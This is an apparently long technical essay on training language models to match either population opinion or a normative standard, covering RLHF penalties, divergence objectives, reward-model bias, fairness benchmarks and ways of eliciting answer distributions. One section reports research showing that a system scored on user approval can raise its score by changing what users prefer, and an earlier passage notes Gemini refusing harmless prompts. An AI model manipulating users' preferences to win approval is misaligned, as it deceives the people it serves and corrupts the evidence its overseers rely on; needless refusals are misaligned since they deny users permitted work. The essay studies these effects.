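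A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any reply that agrees with the view. With preference matching, a penalty of 2.1 reduces the learner's agreement from 30% to 5%. In a country where 70% of adults agree, the same penalty reduces it only to 22%. No finite penalty reduces agreement to exactly zero. Under ordinary RLHF, a small increase in the penalty can cause a large drop in agreement, because the penalty is divided by β along with the rest of the reward. At β = 0.1 and with 70% of adults in favour, a penalty of 0.5 leaves agreement at 97%, while a penalty of 1.2 cuts it to 3%. Because the effect of a penalty depends on how popular the view is, a developer who has promised a particular maximum should use a cap instead.

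A filter removes records before training. If the data contain 300 choices for the agreeing reply and 700 against, deleting half of the 300 leaves 150 out of 850, or 18%. Deleting all 300 makes the remaining data unanimous, so the gap between the rewards keeps growing as long as training continues. But if the developer deletes every comparison on the subject, including the 700, the data no longer favour either answer, and the learner may give the same answer as the starting model. Filtering also destroys evidence the learner would need to tell a user how many people hold the view.

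Training a model towards one side can damage its grasp of the other, even when nobody deletes anything. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday decisions that divide people with different cultural values, such as individualists and collectivists, and rewarded only one side. When trained directly on the preferred answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training data had left out.

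As training went on, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of two replies expressed the opposite view. Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama model a little extra training in matching replies to views. Its success at both tasks rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept the default from its earlier training.

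Real products are trained on many values at once, so the damage may be smaller in them. But a developer who trains a learner to always reject the jobs statement should also check that it can recognise and explain the position of the 30%, and train that ability separately if it has declined.

### Combining the two targets

A developer may want to give some weight to both standards. Let P be the population's distribution (30% agree, 70% disagree), N the norm's (0% and 100%) and Q the learner's. The weight on the norm is λ, a number between 0 and 1. One natural objective is to minimise

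(1 − λ) KL(P ‖ Q) + λ KL(N ‖ Q)

If the learner agrees with probability q, the parts of this expression that depend on q are

−0.3(1 − λ) log q − [1 − 0.3(1 − λ)] log(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = 0.3(1 − λ). With equal weights, the learner agrees 15% of the time, halfway between the two targets.

KL divergence changes when its two distributions are swapped, so the developer could equally well have written

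(1 − λ) KL(Q ‖ P) + λ KL(Q ‖ N)

The second divergence now contains the term q log(q/0), which is infinite whenever q is above zero. The learner must therefore agree 0% of the time, even if the developer gives the norm a weight of only 1%.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for any number of targets, the first objective produces a weighted average of the targets and the second produces a weighted geometric mean. To compute the geometric mean, the developer raises each target's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them. If any target gives an outcome zero probability, the product for that outcome is also zero. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls the average "highly democratic" because every distribution keeps some influence. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking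 in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the second objective "zero-forcing". Papers disagree about which order is "forward" and which is "reverse", so a specification should give the formula.

The table shows how often the learner agrees under each objective.

| Weight on the norm | Average, norm of 0% | Geometric mean, norm of 0% | Geometric mean, norm of 1% |
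|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |

The veto works only if the norm is exactly zero. If the developer sets it to one in a million instead and gives the norm a weight of 0.1, the learner agrees about 10% of the time. Engineers commonly replace a zero with a tiny number to avoid an error message, and doing so here would turn an absolute prohibition into a fairly weak preference.

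A developer may also choose between these objectives without realising it. Supervised training on example answers minimises the divergence from the target to the model. If half the examples are drawn from survey answers and half follow the norm, the model learns the average, 15%. Reinforcement learning normally minimises the divergence from the model to the target. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which deals with training models to reason, this is because the first direction requires samples from the target distribution, which are usually unavailable. For a survey question they are easy to produce, since a program can write "agree" 30% of the time. Two engineers with the same targets and the same weights on them could therefore produce different models, one that agrees 15% of the time after supervised training and one that agrees 0% of the time after reinforcement learning.

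Dierking and colleagues propose an objective of the second kind for use with RLHF. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the usual objective while keeping the model's answers close to that target. The resulting frequencies are a weighted geometric mean of the target and what RLHF alone would have produced. The chosen target changes how often each perspective appears but not how the model expresses it. By their formula, a target of 0% again excludes a perspective entirely. If RLHF alone would produce a perspective 0.02% of the time, a target of 30% with equal weights raises that to only 0.9%. To get close to 30%, the developer has to give the target nearly all the weight.

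In practice, Dierking and colleagues measure the mix of views across all relevant prompts together, because estimating it for each prompt would take too many samples. In early tests in two settings, their method moved a small Llama model closer to its target. But a model can meet a pooled target while leaning in opposite directions on different topics, as in the earlier case of engineers and nurses, so a developer would still need to check individual topics.

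None of these formulas determines the value of λ. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) reviews ways of setting such weights when several sources estimate the same quantity. One can give more weight to the more reliable source, or choose the weights that bring the result as close as possible to all the sources. Reliability doesn't help, because the survey and the norm don't estimate the same quantity. Even if the survey were perfectly accurate and the norm perfectly justified, they would still differ by 30 points. Choosing weights that keep the result close to both assumes that the two deserve equal consideration, which is what the developer was trying to decide.

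A compromise may not be worth having. A learner that agrees 15% of the time misrepresents the public's views and also tells about one user in seven that men have more right to a job. Anyone who chooses 15% should be able to name a purpose it serves better than 30% or 0% would.

### The starting model has values too

Even the objective that returns exactly 30% does so only if the reward model has learned the population's split correctly. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model keeps some of the language model's values.

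Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier study, one developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models before any preference training.

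The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and even that was not enough for a third base model, Qwen. These tests used mostly single words and broad themes, so they don't show how far a base model would shift the answer to the jobs question.

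Even a small shift could matter, though, because RLHF amplifies it. Suppose raters split evenly on a question, but the reward model's base model shifts its predicted preference to 52% for one side. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference model, the trained learner would give that side's answer 69% of the time. The reference model usually comes from a base model too, and may add its own lean.

Before training the learner, a developer can check whether the choice of base model affects the reward model. The developer trains two reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different base model, and calculates the level of agreement each implies for statements with known survey results. If one implies that 30% of people agree with a statement about jobs and the other implies 40%, the difference comes from the base models, and collecting more opinions from the public may not remove it.

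## Letting the standard change with the question

A learner with a single target for the jobs statement, whether 30% or 0%, answers in the same way whatever the user wants to know. But users can raise the subject with quite different aims:

- "Do more men than women have jobs in this country?" calls for employment statistics.
- "How many adults think men should come first when jobs are scarce?" calls for the survey's 30%.
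- "Should I hire the man?" calls for advice, and so for a norm.
- "Write a scene in which a factory manager fills the last vacancy" leaves open whether the scene should show the world as it is or as it should be.

An adaptive learner, one that changes its standard with the question, has to work out what kind of answer the user wants before answering. A developer who chooses the standard according to how a system will be used can settle this in advance for a polling tool, but a general chatbot gets all four kinds of request. Wording often helps, since "how many adults" and "should I" are easy to tell apart. "Do men have more right to a job?" is harder, because the user might want the law, the public's opinion or a moral judgment.

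More training data can solve only part of this problem. With more examples, a learner can get better at guessing what a user wants to know, because that is a fact about the user. But following David Hume, *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that records of what people chose cannot settle what they ought to have chosen, however many records there are. So once the learner has recognised a request for advice, someone still has to supply the norm that the advice should follow.

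*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) similarly distinguishes two tasks. One is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a moral question q. The other is to apply a norm to a case. A model could be excellent at predicting judgments but poor at applying any norm. Yet researchers often present measurements of the values a model endorses as evidence of its normative reasoning.

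Without clear instructions, a model may blend the two standards. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that when language models pick one possibility out of many, their choices shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. Someone who asked a model how much people typically exercise might get a figure between the real average and the recommended amount, which would be wrong as a description and too low as advice.

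### Descriptive, normative and correlation questions

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts fairness tests for language models into three categories. Descriptive tests use questions that facts can settle, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. Normative tests use questions whose answers depend on a value, such as who should get a loan, and people who dispute the value can contest the test. Correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A typical example asks the model to complete "The woman worked as". In this scheme, questions about employment and public opinion are descriptive, and the request for a factory scene is a correlation task.

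Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers that introduced fairness benchmarks by July 2024. In 32 of them, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring which group a person belonged to. More than half were correlation tests. Only three stated their standard fully and also required the model to recognise a difference between groups.

Treating groups alike is sometimes a mistake. American law requires men but not women to register for the draft, and it lets a synagogue consider only Jews for executive director. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

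They use two scores. On the questions where the groups differ, let A be the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong one and C the number that say there is no difference. On the other questions, let D and E be the numbers of answers that pick one group or the other, and F the number that correctly pick neither. Then

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

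The table applies these formulas to three invented models.

| Model | A | B | C | D + E | F | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 600 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Always picks a group | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Rarely picks a group | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Random guessing scores one third on both measures. A model can score high on either one for a bad reason, so a developer needs both. Contextual awareness also leaves out B, so a model that picked the wrong group 990 times and the right one 10 times would score a perfect 1 if it never picked a group when it shouldn't.

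The tests covered ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks, seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so general progress in capability may not improve difference awareness.

When Wang and colleagues added four common debiasing prompts, including requests to give unbiased answers, to the questions for three larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now wrongly say that neither sex was. Similarly, a learner told to be unbiased might deny that 30% of adults agree with the jobs statement.

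Scores fell more on the normative sets, but those falls are harder to interpret. One set has questions about whether more effort should go into raising the representation of Black or white Americans in an occupation, and the expected answer is whichever group is underrepresented. Someone who knows the employment figures but opposes affirmative action would get a low score. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

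### Steering a model to either standard

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) that the same model could follow either standard on request. They had models fill in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour". For each of 60 occupations, they compared the probability of a female pronoun with the percentage of women in that job in American labour statistics.

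With no further instruction, the correlation was around 0.5 to 0.6 at every model size. When the researchers told the largest model to avoid gender stereotypes and had it first write out how it might do so, the correlation fell to nearly 0. The model mostly wrote "their" and otherwise split about evenly between "his" and "her". When they instead gave it the percentages for each job and told it to match them, the correlation rose to nearly 1, which shows only that the model could follow a number it had been given.

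Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which of the two results was more appropriate. The sentence about the nurse is a correlation task, and nothing in it determines which result is appropriate. A novelist may want either pronoun, while someone simulating the staff of a real hospital needs pronouns that match the statistics. Neither result shows what people believe nurses ought to be like.

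Their other experiment had a clearer standard. They took records of law students, changed only the student's race, and asked models whether a professor should admit the student to an oversubscribed class. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend Black students than white ones. The researchers then told it that race must play no part and had it reason about fairness before answering. With those changes, it was 7 points more likely to recommend Black students than white ones.

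The result also depended on how much RLHF the model had received. With the instruction alone, the model went from a gap of 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to parity at about 600 steps and a gap of 10 points in their favour at 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which outcome was better, since some decisions may aim to correct past injustice where the law allows it. That is reasonable in general, but the professor in this prompt had asked for recommendations that ignored race, so a gap of 7 points was a larger error than the original 3. A team that checked only whether discrimination against Black students had fallen would have missed this error and reported a success.

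### How accuracy limits evenness

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved that a model's answers cannot be both very accurate and very evenly spread. They collected 19 American statistics, such as poverty and voter turnout, and asked models which group had the highest or lowest rate. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Evenness is the entropy of the answers, scaled so that it equals 1 when the model names all k groups equally often and 0 when it always names the same one:

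evenness = −(sum of pᵢ log pᵢ for i = 1 to k) / log k

where pᵢ is the share of answers naming group i.

Suppose the model names the correct group with probability a. The other answers have 1 − a to share, and entropy is highest when they share it equally, so each gets (1 − a)/(k − 1). Substituting these values gives the upper limit

evenness ≤ −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With four options and 90% accuracy, the two terms in the brackets are 0.095 and 0.340 after applying the minus sign. Dividing their sum, 0.435, by log 4 (1.386) gives a limit of about 0.31. The limit is still 0.90 at 50% accuracy and falls to 0 at 100%. It also holds for averages over many questions because it is a concave function of accuracy, so varying accuracy across questions never allows a higher average than having the same accuracy on all of them.

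The proof shows a conflict between accuracy and fairness only when the same answers are scored on both. There is no reason to want answers spread evenly across groups when the question is which group has the highest poverty rate. Huang and colleagues score accuracy on such factual questions and fairness on a separate set about individuals, including one in which a security guard must say which of four shoppers is least likely to have stolen something. GPT-4o got 75% of the factual questions right and scored 97% for fairness on the others. The proof does not rule out a model scoring 100% on both sets.

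Their fairness score is flawed, though, because it rates a model as perfect if it answers "male" to every question, including questions about who the likely thief is. The score combines evenness, which is 0 for this model, with a measure of whether a model gives the same spread of answers to "highest" and "lowest" questions. The limit derived above applies only to evenness.

Sorting the questions also doesn't stop facts about groups from affecting judgments about individuals. When Huang and colleagues mentioned the relevant statistic before a question about four people, the models picked someone from the matching group 11 to 28 points more often than chance. Some requests belong to neither set. If a user asks for a portrait of a nurse, the developer still has to choose between matching the workforce and showing a range of people.

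### Google's image generator

Google made that choice for its Gemini app in February 2024 and applied it too widely. According to Huang and colleagues, users who asked for historical pictures got Black Vikings and Asian Nazis. About three weeks after launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

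Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan's examples include prompts that specify a person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and prompts set in a particular culture or period. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

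The norm of diversity was defensible for football players, because the user had not said what the players should look like. A request for German soldiers of the 1940s is descriptive, and applying the same norm to it produced a false picture of the past. A developer who adopts such a norm should therefore state which requests it covers and let explicit instructions override it, so that a user who wants a Black Viking for a fantasy novel can get one by asking.

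### Recognising the question before answering it

By late 2026, some models appropriately changed their answers when the question changed from "who is likely" to "who should", while others hardly did. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, wrote 697 scenarios in which two people have identical qualifications but differ in race, gender or other characteristics. In one, two candidates compete for an interview as a field service technician. Claude Opus 4.6 named the white candidate when asked who was likely to get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but named the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates as equal in both cases.

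Bhargava and colleagues compare how often a model treats the two people equally under each wording. On average, the rate was higher for "should" than for "likely" by 55 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 52 points with Opus 4.6, but 14 points lower with GPT-5.5. Some of the "should" prompts told the model to select one candidate, and without that instruction GPT-5.5's difference was close to zero. Either way, someone who wants GPT-5.5 to forecast discrimination will often get an answer that describes a fair employer instead.

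Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, explain this kind of failure using the psychological idea of heuristic substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. They suggest that a model may be able to recognise a relevant difference between groups, but default to treating the groups equally when it must spot the difference and decide what follows from it in a single step.

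In their remedy, the model first labels a question as one where groups should be treated alike or one where a difference matters, and then answers using that label. They tried this with ten models on the four normative sets from Wang and colleagues. It produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set, even though one rival method gave the model a pair of solved examples from the same set.

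This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the models often used the same shortcut when labelling the questions. Half the questions in each set call for equal treatment, but nine of the ten models gave one label to more than 80% of the questions, on average. Llama 3 8B labelled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as ones where a difference mattered. A model that gives nearly every question that label will pick out groups more often, which raises difference awareness whether or not its judgment has improved.

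Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' labels with correct ones, and separately with reversed ones. Correct labels improved the answers on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. On the other two sets, on harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, it made little difference whether the labels were right or wrong. A developer who adds a labelling step should therefore test whether the model's answers depend on the label.

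In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to label more accurately whether a difference between groups matters for a prompt. Before training, Llama 3 8B labelled 88.6% of prompts as ones where a difference mattered, when it mattered for about half. This is compatible with the claim that models default to equal treatment, because a model can label a question as one where groups differ and still treat the groups alike when it has to decide something.

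Training on another model's explanations raised Llama's accuracy from 39% to about 68%, with nearly all the improvement on questions that call for equal treatment. The training also made some explanations worse. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics in hiring a director of religious education, the trained model correctly said yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues call this harm drift. They searched for such cases, had the teaching model write safer explanations, and trained Llama on those, which reduced the cases by 72.6% with no loss of accuracy. The reduction may be smaller on new prompts, because the prompts used for these repairs came from their test set.

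### The same value in different professions

Even when a learner recognises that a question asks for a norm, the norm can depend on who is giving the advice. A doctor may in rare cases withhold information that would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer's duty of honesty is first to the court, even when the truth hurts the client. Both professions value honesty, but a model that learned only one profession's rule would break the other's.

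Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested whether models keep such rules apart. They used 24 professional codes and regulations to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security, and wrote 107 scenarios. In 95.9% of cases, the twelve models tested recommended the action the codes call for. Their stated reasons varied much more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the right professional rule in 76.9% of its answers, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 2 27B. Many of the other answers appealed to a general principle that happened to give the same result.

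A model that relies on general principles can pass until it meets a case in which following them leads to the wrong answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi looked for such cases by changing how much was at stake while keeping the professional rule the same. Average performance was 93.7% when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, but some individual changes were much larger. Llama 3.1 70B was honest with patients, as the codes require, in every high-stakes answer but in only 8.8% of low-stakes ones. For medical confidentiality, the effect was reversed. Gemma 3 27B kept the patient's secret 92.5% of the time at low stakes and 30% at high stakes, although the danger was never great enough for the codes to permit disclosure.

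In both cases, higher stakes made the models more likely to disclose. That would be sensible for a friend, but a patient relies on the doctor following the rule. No doctors, lawyers or other professionals checked the scenarios, and the sources are mostly British, American or international, so a "correct" answer means one that agrees with those documents. The study still gives developers a useful test for an adaptive learner, which should change its answer when the rule changes but not when the scenario only becomes more dramatic.

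### When the question stays ambiguous

Some questions remain ambiguous after the learner tries to classify them. For these, it can ask the user, give more than one answer, or label its answer.

Asking which standard a user means is worthwhile only when the possible readings lead to different answers. Suppose an American asks, "Do people agree that men should come first for jobs, and is that right?" Most Americans reject the statement, and the statement conflicts with a norm of equal treatment, so a short reply can cover both. In Egypt, where nearly nine in ten respondents agreed, an answer based on majority opinion would be the opposite of one based on the norm, so an unclear question is worth clarifying. Asking also requires someone who can reply, so a company that runs a learner overnight on a thousand tenancy applications has to fix the standard beforehand.

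Giving all the answers works well when they are few and short. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which shows both and leaves the choice to the user. This is harder with a request for a novel's opening chapter, because few people want to read two versions.

At least one AI product now usually gives both sides on political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test by the *Washington Post* in which Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments in 93% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57%, while 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. But presenting both sides of an argument is not the same as applying two standards, because an American who reads one paragraph for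 the jobs statement and one against it doesn't learn that fewer than one in twenty respondents agreed with it, and could infer from the equal space that the country is evenly split.

Labelling avoids this problem. In the running example, the learner could reply in two sentences that 30% of the country's adults agree with the statement, according to a survey it names, and that its own advice on hiring treats men and women equally. The user can check or dispute each claim separately. Labelling seems the best default for text when the learner is unsure what the user meant. It works less well for images, because people often copy a picture without its caption.

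### When the learner changes the views it measures

A developer could let the learner work out the right standard from users' reactions. If people often reply "I meant what most people think", the learner can use this to classify later questions. But reactions also express approval and disapproval, which depend partly on what the learner has already told people, so a learner that updates on them can shift the views it later measures.

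*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that common training methods, which treat people's preferences as fixed, can reward a system for influencing those preferences. A system scored on user approval can raise its score by giving answers people already like or by changing what they like, and the developer sees the same improvement in both cases.

To see how this could change the population standard, suppose every adult uses the learner, and each year the country's rate of agreement moves a tenth of the way towards the learner's. If the learner follows equal treatment and always rejects the jobs statement, agreement falls from 30% to 27% after one year and to about 18% after five. In a new survey, the learner would then be about 18 points from the population instead of 30, although nobody had changed the learner. In a country where 70% agree, ordinary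 RLHF could produce a learner that almost always agrees, and five years of use would raise the country's rate to about 82%. A learner that matched the population exactly would leave the rate unchanged.

The direction of the change matters morally. Many people would welcome a fall in agreement with the jobs statement, more than would welcome a rise. But in both cases the company has changed public opinion and then used the new opinion as evidence of what the public thinks.

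*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop more generally. One AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate some quantity. Each user makes private observations and reports a belief to the system, which gives it a weight λ₁. The system combines the reports and sends the result back to the users, who give it a weight λ₂. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. This makes them overconfident, and the system passes their overconfidence on to everyone else when it combines their next reports.

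The outcome depends on whether this recycled confidence grows or shrinks with each round trip:

- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually converges on the truth.
- If it is greater than 1, nobody's does, and the group becomes confident in a false value.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross the threshold. Real people can escape this in ways the model omits, such as by checking facts elsewhere. They may also give each opinion less weight when there are many. The model also assumes that a true value exists, which is clear for a vaccination rate but disputed for a moral question. For moral questions, the worry is that one view becomes dominant and stays dominant, whether or not it is right.

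Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four contested topics, the agents converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents were language models and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from about 840,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. At all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend in variety turned downwards. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed to a loss, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage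 evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. Messages also reflect what people use a chatbot for, which can change without their opinions changing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a related loop, in which models favour common ways of writing and thinking and users gradually adopt them.

Developers can take precautions before the evidence improves. The simplest is to measure the population's views with a proper survey before release, keep that result, and never replace it with figures inferred from users' reactions. Later surveys will show whether opinion has changed, but not whether the learner caused it. To test for that, Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run. For example, a company could give some consenting users the survey figure alone and others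 the figure with the norm, then ask both groups about the jobs statement some months later.

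## Testing a trained model against both standards

After training a model towards one standard, a developer still has to test how it behaves. The test should measure the model's distance from both standards, even if the model only has to meet one. If the model misses its target, its distance from the other standard helps to show whether it drifted towards that standard or away from both.

1. Fix the standards. Write down the reference population, the survey question, the norm as a number, range or rule, and how close counts as near.
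2. Elicit the learner's distribution of answers, using a method chosen in advance.
3. Calculate its distance from the population's distribution and from the norm's.
4. Break both distances down by group and topic.
5. Read the two distances together.

A team that skips the first step can later pick the standard that makes its learner look best. An American learner that agrees with the jobs statement 12% of the time is 1 point from the Pew Research Center's figure but 7 points from the World Values Survey's. The team should also decide beforehand how to count refusals. Suppose a learner refuses to answer 60% of the time, agrees 12% of the time and disagrees 28% of the time. If the team drops the refusals, 12 of the remaining 40 answers agree, which matches the 30% in the running example even though a user would find that the learner mostly refuses to answer.

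### Three ways to elicit answers

Testers commonly use one of three methods. They can read token probabilities by posing the question with lettered options and recording the probability the model assigns to each letter. They can sample by asking the question many times in fresh conversations and counting the answers. Or they can ask the model to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a single string.

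These methods can give opposite results for the same learner. Suppose it agrees with the jobs statement in 1 of 100 sampled answers but estimates that 28% of adults agree. In the population, 30% agree, so the estimate is off by 2 points and the sampled answers are off by 29. The sampled answers are 1 point from the norm. The norm doesn't apply to the estimate, which only describes other people's views.

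Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found a gap of this kind in real models. They call it emulation when a model answers as one respondent at a time and its many answers together form the distribution, and estimation when the model states the distribution directly. They tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey, for Americans as a whole and for six groups, including Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model sorted them into the survey's categories.

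The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
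| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The post-trained Olmo 32B is the best of the six models at estimation but the second worst at emulation. Its emulation is much worse than giving every option an equal share. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimation error of only 0.142, but it has no public base version for comparison.

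When they emulated people, base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. The sorting step adds some uncertainty, because the sorting model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample and could not use roughly a fifth of the base models' answers. But the gap in emulation error is large and appears in every pair and for every group, so the sorting is unlikely to explain it.

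Other studies mostly agree. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a Llama model that had to choose a destination for flights from Indianapolis kept naming the same few airports, but it covered about 35 when it stated a whole distribution in one reply. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models are more accurate when they state a distribution than when researchers sample from them. Models trained on behavioural data tend to be more accurate when sampled. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second for its sampled answers and last for its stated ones.

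A model may fail to follow a distribution even when the prompt states it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) prompted a small Qwen model to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It could usually identify the distribution and its parameters when asked, and larger models were no better at sampling. Changing the prompt or the sampling method removed at most 19% of the error.

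Their remedy is to train on groups of sampled answers and reward each answer according to how rare it is compared with the target:

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other samples)

If the target is 30% agreement and 10% of the other samples agree, an agreeing answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 and a disagreeing one gets 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4, so training makes agreement more common. The method reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%, still eight times the target. The typical error remained large on families of distributions absent from training. A developer whose learner estimates the population's views well but samples from them badly could try this method, and should retest the learner afterwards.

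### The most likely answer and the shape of the distribution

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, then compared the models' token probabilities with their stated estimates. The two methods gave different most likely answers for 37% of the questions.

Both methods also got the spread of opinion wrong. On a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means that all answers are equally common, the human responses averaged 0.77. With no country specified, the models' token probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51, greatly understating how divided people are, and their stated estimates scored between 0.83 and 0.87, somewhat overstating it.

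Estimates that are too flat can score high where opinion is evenly divided. Olmo 3.1 32B's stated estimates matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one other country or region, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents happened to be spread almost evenly over the options. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, an even split scores 0.863 for Mongolia and the model scored 0.888. For the United States, an even split scores 0.800 and the model scored 0.892. Subtracting the even split's score leaves 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States, although the model's own scores for the two countries are nearly equal.

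Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions to keep the shape of the stated estimate and the most likely answer from the token probabilities. Across six models, this raised agreement on the most likely answer from 71.6% of questions to 95.6%, but the distance from human opinion grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may be useful for simulating respondents, but it is a poor test result because no user receives it. Their other recommendation, to report both the distance from the population and how often the two methods agree, is more useful to a tester.

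The right method depends on how people will use the learner. If a ministry wants to know how many adults hold a view, the tester should check the learner's stated estimates. If a company wants simulated respondents, the tester should sample the learner's answers in those roles. For a chatbot that gives advice, the tester should sample complete replies in the chatbot's own voice, with the product's settings. Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but many providers reveal only the few highest, and Grief-Albert and colleagues warn that an option's position in the list can distort them. A tester who must use them should repeat each question with the options in a different order.

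If a tester reports only that "the model is 2 points from the population", readers can't tell whether the tester measured token probabilities, sampled answers or stated estimates.

### Allowing for chance

Even a learner that perfectly matched the population's 30% agreement rate would, by chance, miss it by about 3.7 points on average over 100 answers. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the average error that a perfect learner would make with the same number of answers. If a learner agrees in 38 of 100 answers, its measured distance is 8 points and its excess distance is about 4.3. With 1,000 answers, the average error from chance falls to about 1.2 points, which is small enough to test whether a learner is within 5 points of the target.

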